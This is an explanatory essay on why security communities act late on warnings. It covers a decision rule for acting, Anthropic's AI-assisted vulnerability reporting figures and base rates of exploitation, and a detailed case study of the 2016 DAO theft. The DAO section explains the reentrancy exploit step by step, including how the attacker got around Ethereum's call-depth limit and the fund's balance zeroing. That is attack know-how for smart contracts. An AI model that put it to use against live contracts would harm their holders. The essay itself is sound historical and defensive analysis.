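# Why security communities act after incidents, and what that suggests for warnings about AI

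## Warnings, demonstrations and incidents

Much computer security work begins when a researcher, a customer or one of the company's own engineers finds a flaw in a program and tells the people responsible for it. Sometimes they fix it within days, but sometimes they do nothing for months and fix it only the week after an attacker has found the same flaw and used it to steal money or records.

Security practitioners often complain that flaws usually get fixed only after someone exploits them. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) shared an abstract by the policy specialist Melissa Hathaway, who wants an end to "reactive or fragmented" handling of newly found flaws. A well-known example is the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The thief used a type of flaw that an earlier audit had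 identified, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016).

The strong version of the complaint is that communities never act on a warning until an incident forces them to. The weak version is that they do act beforehand, but much later than the warning justified, and they do too little. The strong version is false, because many flaws have been repaired before an incident forced anyone to act. The weak version is harder to test, because that requires deciding what counts as a warning and how much action a warning deserves.

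### One flaw in three stages

Suppose a company sells ticketing software to theatres. When a customer returns a ticket, the software sends the refund immediately but doesn't mark the ticket as returned until midnight. Anyone who notices can keep returning the same ticket until then and collect a refund each time.

In March, an engineer at one of the theatres reads the code and emails the company to say that the refund function in version 4 can pay twice for one ticket. Her email is a warning, a statement made before any loss that a particular system can fail in a particular way. Nobody answers. In April, she sets up a private copy of the software with made-up customers and writes a twenty-line program that collects forty refunds on a single ticket. Her program is a demonstration, working proof that someone can produce the failure, given before anyone has lost anything. In August, a stranger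 runs much the same program against real theatres over a holiday weekend and steals $2 million. The theft is an incident, an event in which the failure happens to a system in real use.

Security engineers call the mistake in the refund function a vulnerability. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* describes this as an undesirable and probably unintended feature that lets an attacker do things they otherwise couldn't. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws for decades.) An exploit is a technique or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The engineer's twenty lines are a proof of concept, the security term for a demonstration. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only the people who install it.

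In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately, and the two agree on when and how to tell the public, preferably along with a fix. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a continuing disagreement over the timing. Vendors consider it irresponsible to publish a flaw before a patch exists, while finders object to leaving the flaw unpatched. Customers who run the software want to know which of them will fix it.

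Counting demonstrations as incidents can distort the record of when attacks began. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) used public records to date events in the life of 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities, including the report to the vendor, the first public exploit, the first observed exploitation and the patch. In the first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates came from an error by one data collector, which had logged the publication of an exploit as an attack. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* (2026), an entry on cryptocurrency thefts in its monitor of AI events, makes a similar distinction. It classifies an event as an incident, rather than a hazard, if harm has already occurred.

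Real flaws do not always pass through the stages in order. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite Bilge and Dumitraş, who identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before they were disclosed. There was no public warning to ignore, so such cases are not evidence for or against the complaint.

### From warning to effect

A warning has no effect unless several people act on it. Someone has to send it, and it has to reach a person who can respond. That person must believe it and put it ahead of other work. Someone must then write a fix, and whoever runs the system must install it in time. A failure at any of these steps looks much the same from outside, because a known flaw remains open.

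Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, uses them to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and reports the results to maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) has published a detailed count of how many of these warnings drop out along the way.

| What had happened by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude proposed a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
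| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| A maintainer received a report | 5,087 |
| A maintainer replied | 3,635 |
| A maintainer released a fix | 629 |

The rows do not form a strict funnel, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Only 1,862 came through the security firms. Many flaws that the firms or Anthropic have confirmed have not yet reached maintainers, because nobody has had the capacity to report them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed flaws also include some that maintainers do not intend to fix.

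Maintainers had fixed about 12% of what they received. Patches take a long time to write and some of the unchecked reports are surely mistaken, so this figure doesn't show that maintainers ignored the rest. The number of fixes is also in dispute. *Glasswing* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, explains that the security firm VulnCheck counts 217 because it includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic's count of 629 includes every flaw for which a fix has been released, whether or not the maintainer answered the report.

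Maintainers repaired many flaws without an incident to prompt them, which contradicts the claim that security communities act only after incidents. By 9 November, VulnCheck had found 442 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities that credited Anthropic, and it knew of attacks on two of them.

Software maintainers have their own complaints about whether reports are accurate and how severely they are rated. KIberblick recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, received five findings marked as confirmed, but hours of checking confirmed only one flaw, of low severity. It also cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who has been through this will reasonably treat the next report as less urgent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models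 this effect for weather warnings by letting the share of people who comply depend on the rate of false alarms.

Even when everyone believes a warning, a fix may not be available. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) covers Maven, a system programmers use to share Java packages. For 106 flaws, the repaired release came out only after the US national vulnerability database had published the flaw. Projects that relied on those packages then had no fix to install for weeks to months. Once a patch is released, users still have to install it, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own 629 patches.

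People almost always take time to act on a warning, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public alerts. Whatever the hazard or source, they try to understand the message, decide whether to believe it, work out whether it applies to them, and look for confirmation from others. A delay is therefore poor evidence of neglect unless we know how long it lasted and what the recipients did in the meantime.

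For software, the public record has very little on this. Of the 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined, none had a public date for the report to the vendor or for the vendor's acknowledgement. Their data show evidence of a patch before evidence of exploitation for 307 vulnerabilities and after it for 59. These counts may make vendors look faster than they were, because most of the exploitation dates are only the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw, and the attacks may have begun long before. Such dates cannot settle the weak version. Most of the useful evidence comes from single cases in which the correspondence survives.

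### When a warning justifies action

A simple decision rule supplies the missing standard. Act on a warning when

p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the event happens if nobody acts, L is the loss if it does, s is the share of that loss that falls on the person who received the warning, and C is the cost of acting. Meteorologists have long used the rule without s, in the form "protect when p is greater than C/L". Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, takes a cost of one tenth of the loss as typical for users of weather warnings, so such a user should act once the chance of the event passes one in ten.

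Suppose that in March the ticketing company puts the chance of a theft in the coming year at 5%. A theft would cost $2 million in all, and rewriting and testing the refund function would cost $30,000. The company's contracts leave most losses with the theatres, so its own share, s, is 20%. The left side of the rule is 0.05 × 0.2 × $2,000,000, or $20,000, which is less than the cost of the repair, so the company does nothing. For the company and the theatres together, s is 1 and the expected loss is $100,000, so the repair is worth its cost. The company would need to put the chance of theft above 7.5% before acting, although the group should act at anything above 1.5%. Suppose somebody at the company then watches the April demonstration and raises the estimate to 10%. The company's expected loss becomes $40,000, and the repair goes ahead without an incident.

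Where does the 5% come from? A recipient who knows nothing special about a warning has little to go on except the base rate, the share of all warnings of that kind that real harm follows. When harm is rare, the rule becomes very demanding of whoever issues the warnings. Stephenson works out how much more often warnings must precede real events than non-events if following them is to cost less on average than never acting. With r for C/L and f for the frequency of the event, the ratio must exceed

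(r / (1 − r)) × ((1 − f) / f)

If protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent and the event happens on one day in thirty, acting on a warning is worthwhile only when the warning is at least about 3.2 times as likely on days with the event as on days without it. For an event that happens on one day in a thousand, the ratio must be at least 111, and few warning systems discriminate that well.

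The rule minimises average loss, but a theatre that a single large theft would bankrupt has reason to accept more false alarms than the rule allows. In Stephenson's example, the policy with the lowest average loss has a false-alarm rate of 0.08, while the policy that best limits very bad outcomes has a rate of 0.23. The rule also assumes that people must act now or never. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends it to people who can wait for better information, and their choice should depend on how much they lose by waiting and how quickly the forecasts improve. A company that asks for a demonstration before it spends $30,000 may just be waiting for a better forecast.

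Four explanations of late action compete, and each turns on a different part of the rule:

- p is usually low. Most warnings come to nothing, so holding out for proof is sensible.
- s is usually low. The people who get the warning would not pay for the loss.
- Nobody does the sum, because the warning gets lost on its way to anyone who could act on it.
- People do the sum tolerably well, and the rest of us remember only the cases where it failed.

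More than one of these explanations can be true of the same flaw. The ticketing company had a low s and left an email unanswered for at least a month. But the explanations call for different remedies. Making vendors liable for losses would help a good deal if the problem is a low s, and hardly at all if the email never got through.

### Seven features of a warning

Two warnings about equally serious flaws can fare very differently, and some of the difference may lie in the warnings themselves. Seven features allow a comparison across cases:

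- It names the flaw. "The refund function can pay twice" tells a developer where to look.
- It names the system, down to the version if possible.
- It comes with a demonstration.
- It comes from a credible source.
- It reaches someone with the authority to order the work.
- It comes with a fix, or at least with usable instructions.
- It leaves time to act.

Several of these factors change the values in the rule. A demonstration or a trusted sender raises the recipient's estimate of p, and a ready-made patch lowers C. Others affect whether anyone applies the rule at all.

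The list has some support from outside software. The National Academies' review concludes that public warnings are more likely to prompt timely action when they cover guidance, time, location, the hazard and its consequences, and the source. These closely match five of the seven items on the list. Authority is missing, probably because a household can decide for itself to leave a flooded street, while an engineer usually cannot decide for a company to stop selling tickets. Demonstration is also missing, although the review finds that people act more readily when they can see signs of the hazard.

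There is also a hint from software. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI-assisted search for vulnerabilities, and checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. This is only loosely comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because the two efforts differ in scale and the maintainers receiving Anthropic's reports face a much longer queue.

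Time to act is the feature changing fastest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period the company allows before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. The company reasons that other AI models will increasingly find the flaws that one model can find, so vendors can no longer count on months of secrecy. Anthropic will also turn to an outside coordinator if a vendor has not replied after 15 days, down from 30, and says it will keep supplying a patch or workaround where it can. It will negotiate timetables for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

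## The DAO in 2016, when a known flaw had a written fix

The theft from The DAO suits close study because most of the warnings were public and dated, and anyone can still read the code. The developers had heard about the bug and had written a two-line fix, but it would not have stopped the thief, and under the fund's own rules nobody could have installed any fix in the time available. The usual account, that they lost the money because they hadn't installed the fix yet, is roughly true but leaves out both of these facts.

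### A fund that nobody could edit

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, and its currency is ether. The computers also run programs stored on the ledger, called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold ether and pay it out according to instructions that nobody can change once the program is on the ledger. People who put money into one have to trust its code instead of a manager. Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016) pointed out in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* that a bug in a smart contract may put money beyond recovery, whereas a bug in a desktop program may crash it.

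The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was a smart contract that worked roughly like a venture capital fund without managers. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote the code and hoped the fund would finance its plans for smart locks. The token sale opened on 30 April 2016 and ran for 27 days. Buyers sent ether and received tokens that carried votes. According to *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021), lead developer Christoph Jentzsch had expected to raise $5 million. The sale brought in about 11.5 million ether, then worth some $150 million, or around 14% of all ether in existence. *Revisiting "The DAO"*, by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, puts the number of accounts holding tokens at 22,873.

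Members voted on how to spend the money. Eleven curators first checked that a proposal wasn't an obvious attempt to loot the fund, and token holders then had at least 14 days to vote. To pass, a proposal needed a majority of the votes cast and a minimum turnout, which ranged from 20% to 53% of all tokens and rose with the sum requested. A member who wanted to leave had to propose a "split", wait seven days, move her share into a new copy of the fund called a child DAO, and then wait 27 more days before she could start getting it back as ordinary ether.

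Nobody, including Slock.it, could edit The DAO's code. The only way to repair it was for members to vote to move the money into a new contract with better code. But Hacking Distributed, the blog of the Cornell computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer and colleagues, noted on the day of the theft that the upgrade function could not move the surplus of about 275,000 ether that late buyers had paid into a separate account.

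### How one balance pays out a hundred times

The flaw is reentrancy, in which a program pays out before updating its records, so the receiver can call it again before the update and collect repeatedly. Thieves have used it against other contracts since 2016.

Suppose a fund holds 1,000 coins and owes one member, Ada, 10 of them. The function that pays members has three steps:

1. Read from the records how much the fund owes the member.
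2. Send that amount.
3. Set the record to zero.

This works for an ordinary recipient. But an Ethereum recipient can also be a smart contract, and sending it money can run its code. The fund's function waits at step 2 until that code has finished. So Ada collects her money through her own contract, which requests another withdrawal whenever money arrives. The fund's function then starts again at step 1. Because the first withdrawal hasn't reached step 3, the record still shows 10, and the fund sends another 10.

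| Ada's request | Record when the fund reads it | Coins sent | Coins left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 2nd | 10 | 10 | 980 |
| 3rd | 10 | 10 | 970 |
| 50th | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| 100th | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ada's contract then stops making requests. The fund reaches step 3 and runs it a hundred times in a row, setting the record to zero each time, but too late to protect the money.

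The fix is to swap steps 2 and 3. The fund reads Ada's record of 10 coins, sets it to zero and then sends the coins. When her contract requests another withdrawal, the fund reads zero and sends nothing. She leaves with 10 coins and the fund keeps 990. The ticketing company made the same kind of mistake in its refund function, but its records stayed wrong until midnight, whereas the fund's are wrong only while a single transaction runs.

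### Warnings from 2014 to June 2016

Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, dates the first warning to August 2014, when his colleague Andrew Miller described how attackers could drain contracts by re-entering them. The following year, the security consultancy Least Authority audited Ethereum before its launch, and Hacking Distributed credited that audit with identifying the flaw.

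Least Authority's *Ethereum* describes the firm's audit as more a close look at two features of the design than a "security audit" as such. The features were the fees that programs pay to run and the puzzle that computers solve to add to the ledger (Ethereum Foundation, 2015). A December 2015 post, swende.se's *Devcon1 and contract security*, credits the audit with finding a related flaw, in which an attacker nests so many calls inside one another that a contract's payment fails without the contract detecting the failure. The DAO did not exist yet, so Least Authority could tell programmers what to be careful about but could not warn anyone that this particular fund would fail.

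The best-known warning came on 26 May 2016, when Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Sirer asked the new fund's curators, one of whom was Zamfir, to approve no proposals until members had upgraded the code. They had seven concerns. Voting "no" locked up a member's tokens until the vote closed, so doubters would tend to leave or abstain, and bad proposals would look more popular than they were. A large investor could exploit this by adding a block of "yes" votes at the last minute. An attacker could follow a departing member into her child DAO, buy 53% of it and hold her money to ransom. Attackers could also frighten members into selling their tokens cheaply, or into leaving the fund and forfeiting the surplus that late buyers had paid. A cartel could empty the fund through a series of respectable-looking proposals. And someone could tie up votes in a long ballot while rushing a hostile proposal through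 a short one.

Reentrancy is not among the seven. Mark and colleagues observed that computer programs usually contain bugs and that smart contracts are hard to update, but they were analysing incentives. However, Sirer wrote in a 2026 article that the thief exploited some of the vulnerabilities they had warned about. The closest match in the 2016 text is the general point that the split process left departing members open to attack. The thief did use a split, but a moratorium on funding proposals would not have stopped it, because a split requests no funding and needs no approval from the curators.

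The moratorium paper did have some effect. Its acknowledgements thank Jentzsch for comments on the draft, so Slock.it knew of it from the start. The upgrade Slock.it announced 17 days later included changes to address the bias against voting "no".

The warning about reentrancy came in the second week of June. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* traces it to chriseth, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, who mentioned in passing an attack on a type of contract that holds money. Peter Vessenes, founder of the Blockchain Foundation, thought the attack was terrible and wrote a blog post about it, which Gerard dates to 9 June in *The DAO*, a chapter from a sceptical book on cryptocurrency. Vessenes told programmers that if their contract kept track of user balances and they hadn't been very careful, it was "probably vulnerable to being emptied", and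 he offered two ways to fix it.

Someone connected with Maker DAO, a separate Ethereum project, read the post, tried the attack on Maker's own code and reported on Reddit that it worked. This was the only demonstration in this sequence of events, and it was not on The DAO's code. After reading the Reddit post, a member of The DAO's forum called eththrowa looked for the same pattern in The DAO and found it in the function meant to pay members their share of any future profits. Stephan Tual, a founder of Slock.it, replied promptly and posted a link to a fix the next day. He also publicly thanked eththrowa in a message that ForkLog reprinted.

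On 12 June Tual announced version 1.1 of the code and reassured investors, writing that the bug was "not an issue that is putting any DAO funds at risk today", as quoted in CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* (2016). His reason was that the faulty function paid out profits, and the fund had none to steal because it had not yet invested in anything.

Five days later, on 17 June, someone began draining the fund.

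### Why the written fix would have failed

When a member left The DAO through a split, the code sent her share of the fund to the child DAO, then paid her any profits still due, and only then set her balance to zero. The thief was after the fund, not the profits. Phil Daian, then a doctoral student at Cornell, worked through the consequences of this order in *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (2016), which he published within about a day of the theft.

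In the example, Ada has 10 coins in the fund and no profits due. She asks to leave. The fund moves 10 coins to her child DAO and then makes her profit payment, which is worth next to nothing but runs the code in her contract. That code submits the same request again. The fund has not yet reached the line that sets her balance to zero, so it moves another 10 coins. In the real theft these payments were 0.00000002 ether each, and Daian found that the attack would have worked with no profits at all.

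Slock.it's fix made the profits function record each payment before making it, which stopped anyone from collecting the same profits twice. But it didn't change how the split function handled a member's balance. On a second request, version 1.1 would have calculated that Ada was due zero and sent her zero. On Ethereum, a zero payment sent this way still runs the recipient's code, so her contract could have kept asking to leave. Daian concluded that 1.1 was open to the same attack. Junion's video, which says that swapping the two lines could have prevented the whole thing, is therefore wrong about the swap Slock.it wrote. Preventing the attack required the split function to set the member's balance to zero before paying her anything.

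The thief faced two more obstacles. Ethereum limited how deeply calls could nest, so a single run could repeat the split only about thirty times. At the end of the run, the code would also set the thief's balance to zero, leaving no tokens for another run. To avoid this, the thief's contract transferred its tokens to a second account at the deepest point of each run. The code then zeroed an account that was already empty, and the thief moved the tokens back and began the next run.

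According to Daian, so many people missed the flaw because reviewers read one function at a time and assume that a call to a safe function is safe. After the fix, the profits function was safe by itself. The split function would have been safe if it hadn't called the profits function, but because it did, anyone could empty the fund. Slock.it had also had the code reviewed by people who should have been good at finding such flaws. Sirer's blog noted that the designer of Solidity, the contract's language, had gone through it. A security firm had too, although Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) found that the only report Slock.it linked to was three pages long.

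Vessenes had warned about any contract that kept balances, not about profits in particular, and had said that nearly everyone should check. Anyone who followed his advice on 10 June and checked The DAO's code for every balance it updated after calling someone else's program would have found the split function. Eththrowa found one instance of the pattern, and Slock.it seems to have treated the warning as if it applied only to that instance.

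### Did a professor find it first?

According to Junion, a Cornell professor reading the code on Monday 13 June found a serious bug on line 666 that might let an attacker with $10 withdraw it over and over. Slock.it acknowledged the problem but called an attack infeasible, and the thief struck that Friday. The professor is evidently Sirer. If this account is right, someone pointed out the vulnerable line four days before the theft, to no effect.

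The dates don't fit. Slock.it published its reassurance on 12 June, after eththrowa's forum post and the day before the supposed discovery. Sirer's writing from that week doesn't match either. On 16 June his blog covered a different flaw, in which contracts fail to check whether a payment has gone through. In his post on the 17th he called reentrancy well known and credited Least Authority and Vessenes. Ten years later, in an article about having warned people, he mentioned Miller's 2014 warning and the moratorium but not line 666.

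Some evidence points the other way. CoinDesk's *Cornell Professor Calls for 'DAO 2.0' Movement* (2016), from the week after the theft, credits Sirer with helping to identify the bug and says he published an overview of the "recursive call" problem beforehand. That sounds like a mix-up with the moratorium paper, which doesn't discuss the problem. Daian is a better witness. He thanked Sirer for alerting him to the attack before it became public and added that the two of them had come very close. But he also wrote that Sirer described the attack after it had taken place on the blockchain.

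So Sirer probably worked out the attack independently, and he may well have had suspicions earlier in the week. Neither he nor Daian mentions telling Slock.it or the curators before the money moved, so this was not a case of people ignoring his warning.

### The theft and the hard fork

The thief took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. WithSecure Labs (2016) estimated the loss at $53 million. The price of ether fell from $20.51 on the Thursday before the theft to $11.81 on the Monday after, according to CIO, so ether holders who had never invested in The DAO also lost money.

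The fund's slow exit now helped the victims, because the thief could not empty the child DAO holding the stolen ether for at least 27 days. On the day of the theft, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a soft fork in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016). This software change would make the computers running Ethereum refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. He also advised programmers to keep less than about $10 million in most contracts.

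On 21 June a group of volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood used the thief's method to empty the rest of the fund into child DAOs that they controlled. They moved about 8.1 million ether, according to BitMEX. A week later Hacking Distributed (2016) showed that the soft fork would open the network to a new attack. Computers would have to run each transaction to find out whether it touched the stolen money, and discard the transaction if it did, so an attacker could keep them busy with worthless work. Ethereum's developers dropped the soft fork.

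That left a hard fork, a change to the rules that breaks with the old version of the ledger. On 20 July Ethereum's users adopted software that moved all of The DAO's ether, stolen or not, into a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Ether holders had voted on the idea, with one vote per ether, and 87% of the votes were in favour. Objectors could point to The DAO's published terms, which stated that its code overrode any description of what the fund was supposed to do. On a literal reading, the thief had broken no rule. They also complained, as Fortune (2016) reported, that some of the influential people lobbying for the fork had money in The DAO. A minority kept running the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic, where the theft still stands. The thief's coins on it were worth around $7 million that September. Investors had withdrawn 97% of their ether on the main ledger by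 late 2017.

### What a faster response would have taken

Slock.it's fix came about three days after Vessenes's post. The warning spread from a blog to Reddit to a members' forum and reached the people who had written the code, who believed it and set to work. Most of the common reasons warnings fail do not apply here. The first real failure was in working out what the warning meant for The DAO, when Slock.it decided that the flaw affected one function and that nobody could profit from that function yet.

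The second failure dated from April. Even if Slock.it had written the right fix and put it to a vote on 12 June, the vote could not have closed before 26 June, nine days after the theft. To close by the 17th, it would have had to open by 3 June, six days before Vessenes published anything. Turnout would also have been a problem, because a proposal to move the entire fund, the largest possible, would presumably have needed a quorum near the 53% maximum. Mark and colleagues had already doubted whether enough members were paying attention to change the curators by vote.

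The thief needed only a split that had completed its seven days. WithSecure Labs infers that the thief's split began by 10 June, a day after Vessenes's post, and that the thief may have been acting on the post. That is possible, but the evidence is thin, since members routinely proposed splits to leave. Even so, any attacker who read the same blogs as the defenders had an advantage, because the defenders needed twice as long to act.

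The decision rule gives a rough estimate of when an emergency move to a new contract would have been worth it for the members as a group, who bore the whole loss, so that s is 1. The upgrade would have cost them about 275,000 ether of stranded surplus, against a fund of 11.5 million. If they expected an attacker to take everything, acting made sense once the chance of an attack passed 2.4%. If they expected to lose the third that the thief actually took, the threshold was about 7.6%. After a public post explaining the attack and a successful test on a neighbouring project, it is hard to see how anyone could have put the chance below either figure unless they were sure that the bug was harmless, as Slock.it was. A second reviewer told to prove Tual wrong would have been cheap by comparison.

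Although the flaw in the split function had been correctly diagnosed by 12 June, members still had few options. They could have sold their tokens, but that would only have passed the risk to someone else. A split proposed on the 12th would not have completed until the 19th, and the child DAO would have had the same bug. Mark and colleagues had recommended a function that let members withdraw their ether at once. If correctly written, it would have given members a way out, as would a switch that let the curators freeze payments. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) lists an argument, made after the theft, that smart contracts need escape hatches of this kind. Slock.it would have had to build in either one before launch, and a freeze controlled by a few people was hard to reconcile with a fund that advertised its code as "unstoppable".

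One remedy did fit into the time available, the one the Robin Hood group used on 21 June. The group joined a split that another member had proposed and that was about to complete its seven days, persuaded large holders to donate tokens so that each pass would move more ether, and drained the fund faster than the copycat attackers who had by then appeared. In principle, somebody could have done this on 13 or 14 June if a suitable split was coming due. But they would have had to take about $150 million from thousands of strangers, without permission, to protect them from a theft that had not happened, while the company that wrote the code was telling them their money was safe.

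## The view that waiting for proof is a sensible filter

Anyone who had drained The DAO on 13 June 2016 to protect its members would have been acting on a warning alone. The first of the four explanations is that people wait for proof because most warnings come to nothing, so the chance of harm, p, is usually low. Repairs also cost money, and a community that fixed every flaw anyone mentioned would have time for little else. Waiting for proof allows a few thefts, but people who defend the practice think that fixing every reported flaw would cost more.

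### How often harm follows

Ethereum is a good place to check this, because anyone can replay its past transactions. Perez and Livshits (2019), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, gathered the results of six academic tools that scan contracts for known types of flaw. The tools had covered 821,219 contracts and flagged 23,327, which together held about 3.12 million ether, or about $600 million at 2020 prices. Perez and Livshits then replayed more than 20 million transactions, looking for signs of each kind of attack. For reentrancy, the sign is a contract receiving a call from a program it is still paying. They found 463 contracts that someone might have exploited, 1.98% of those flagged, and at most 8,487 ether taken, 0.27% of what the flagged contracts held.

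The true figures are probably lower still, because the search counted any suspicious callback as an attack. Reentrancy accounted for 6,076 of the 8,487 ether, and about 5,880 of that came from one Maker DAO contract in June 2016. The people who wrote the contract moved that ether themselves to check whether the flaw was real, and this is evidently the test that eththrowa read about on Reddit. Excluding that test leaves about 2,600 ether, less than 0.1% of the stake.

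Most of the flagged contracts weren't worth robbing, since only about 2,000 held any ether and ten of those held 95% of it. Perez and Livshits were able to inspect five of the six richest and found no flaw that an outsider could exploit. One tool had flagged the richest, the Ethereum Foundation's wallet, for reentrancy, but only the wallet's owners could make the call in question. The tools' results also differed. Among contracts that two of them had both examined, at least one tool reported reentrancy in 774, but both reported it in only 185.

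Later work found similar results. *Why Smart Contracts Reported as Vulnerable Were Not Exploited* reports that 75% of 4,364 contracts flagged by seven detectors were unexploitable. Even hand-picked examples are not always exploitable. For *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025), researchers tried to write a working attack on each of 143 contracts in a collection of known vulnerable code, and succeeded with 91. Of the other 52, 30 had flaws only in theory, because nobody but the owner could reach them or because they caused no harm.

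A flag from a scanning tool is weaker evidence than an email from an engineer who has read the code, so these figures make the case for waiting look stronger than it is. The public register of vulnerabilities in ordinary software is a better comparison, because some organisation has at least thought each entry worth registering. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The share was similar for flaws found with the help of AI, at 14 of 1,061. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the register has since passed 100,000 new entries for the year, more than double the total for 2025, and the exploited share is still about 1.4%.

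The 1.4% understates the chance that a flaw published this year will ever be exploited. Many of the 495 were old flaws. The ratio would still roughly match that chance if the register grew at a steady pace, but it is growing very fast, and attacks often come months or years after publication. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue register numbers, which raises the total without making anyone less safe. Estimates of exploitation also vary. *Google*, Greig's (2026) article for the news site The Record, reports that Google's researchers found only 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* puts the share of published flaws that are ever seen exploited at around 5%, citing a scoring system run by FIRST, an association of incident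 responders.

### The decision rule at a 1.4% base rate

If the ticketing company knew only that the March email reported a software flaw, it would have to use a base rate for p. At 1.4%, the expected loss is 0.014 × $2,000,000, or $28,000, and the repair costs $30,000. Even if the company and the theatres pooled their money, so that s is 1, they would do slightly better to leave the flaw alone. At 5%, which was the company's first guess and is also Trend Micro's figure, the group's expected loss exceeds the cost of the repair. The decision therefore depends on the base rate, and respectable sources disagree about it by a factor of three or four.

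The case for waiting for proof gets stronger when there are many warnings. Suppose there are 1,000 warnings like the engineer's, 14 of which lead to a $2 million theft. Testing each one by trying to build a demonstration costs $2,000, and 750 of the tests fail, roughly matching the three quarters of flagged contracts that turned out to be unexploitable. The 14 must be among the 250 that succeed, since a thief can only use a flaw that works.

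| Policy | Total cost if every theft costs $2 million | Total cost if one theft costs $50 million and happens before anyone demonstrates the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | $28 million | $76 million |
| Repair after every warning | $30 million | $30 million |
| Repair after a demonstration | $9.5 million | $59.5 million |

In the middle column, the filter is easily the cheapest policy, and would remain so even if nine of the fourteen thieves got there before the testers. In the right-hand column, a single large theft wipes out the savings, and repairing everything costs half as much as waiting.

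The sample that Perez and Livshits studied contains neither The DAO nor the Parity wallet, a program whose failure in November 2017 froze $280 million of ether. The DAO's thief took more ether than all 23,327 flagged contracts held combined. Adding The DAO to the sample as one more contract, with its 11.5 million ether, would leave the share of contracts exploited at about 2% but raise the share of money lost from 0.27% to roughly 25%. This calculation is biased, since it adds a known catastrophe and none of the large contracts that survived. Still, the right-hand column could be the more realistic one, and a count of exploited cases is almost no help in deciding between the two.

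The base rates also don't quite measure p in the rule, which is the chance of harm if nobody acts. Vendors patched many of the flaws behind the 1.4% figure and customers installed the patches, so the chance of harm without any action must be higher. The Ethereum figure is less affected, since nobody can patch a contract once it is on the ledger, and the share there was still only 2%. But owners could have moved their money out, so that figure may also be somewhat low.

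### "PoC or GTFO"

Security researchers have a rude name for the filter, "PoC or GTFO", which means show a proof of concept or get out. The pseudonymous writer lc explained it to outsiders in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Colleagues give a hacker no credit for arguing that a flaw exists, however persuasively, until somebody has made the failure happen, ideally in a product people use and at least in a toy program.

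lc's argument is mostly about how badly people judge predictions of trouble when nobody enforces such a norm. Nobody notices the company that ransomware didn't hit. If a researcher predicts fifty disasters, people remember the two that happened, so it pays to list everything that could conceivably go wrong. It also pays to sound alarmed, because alarm raises the salaries of people who sell protection. Then there are honest mistakes. Beginners write a great many attacks that almost work, because the engineers on the other side have thought about the obvious moves and the attack fails on some small detail the beginner has never heard of. lc compares them to chess players who "see ghosts", meaning threats that aren't on the board. A demand for a demonstration screens out all of these people, since none of them has anything to show.

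The norm of waiting for proof is also supposed to lead to better repairs. lc imagines a partygoer in the 1980s warning the programmer of fingerd, a small network program, about a kind of attack he has heard described. The attacker sends the program more text than it has room for, and the excess overwrites the memory that controls what the program does next. Neither of them fully understands this, so they agree on a defence that doesn't stop it, and years later most of the internet goes down. (The real Morris worm of 1988 spread partly through fingerd.) If they had built the attack first, they could have tested each proposed defence against it. lc admits that the internet still goes down in this version of the story, because the attacker invents a cleverer attack.

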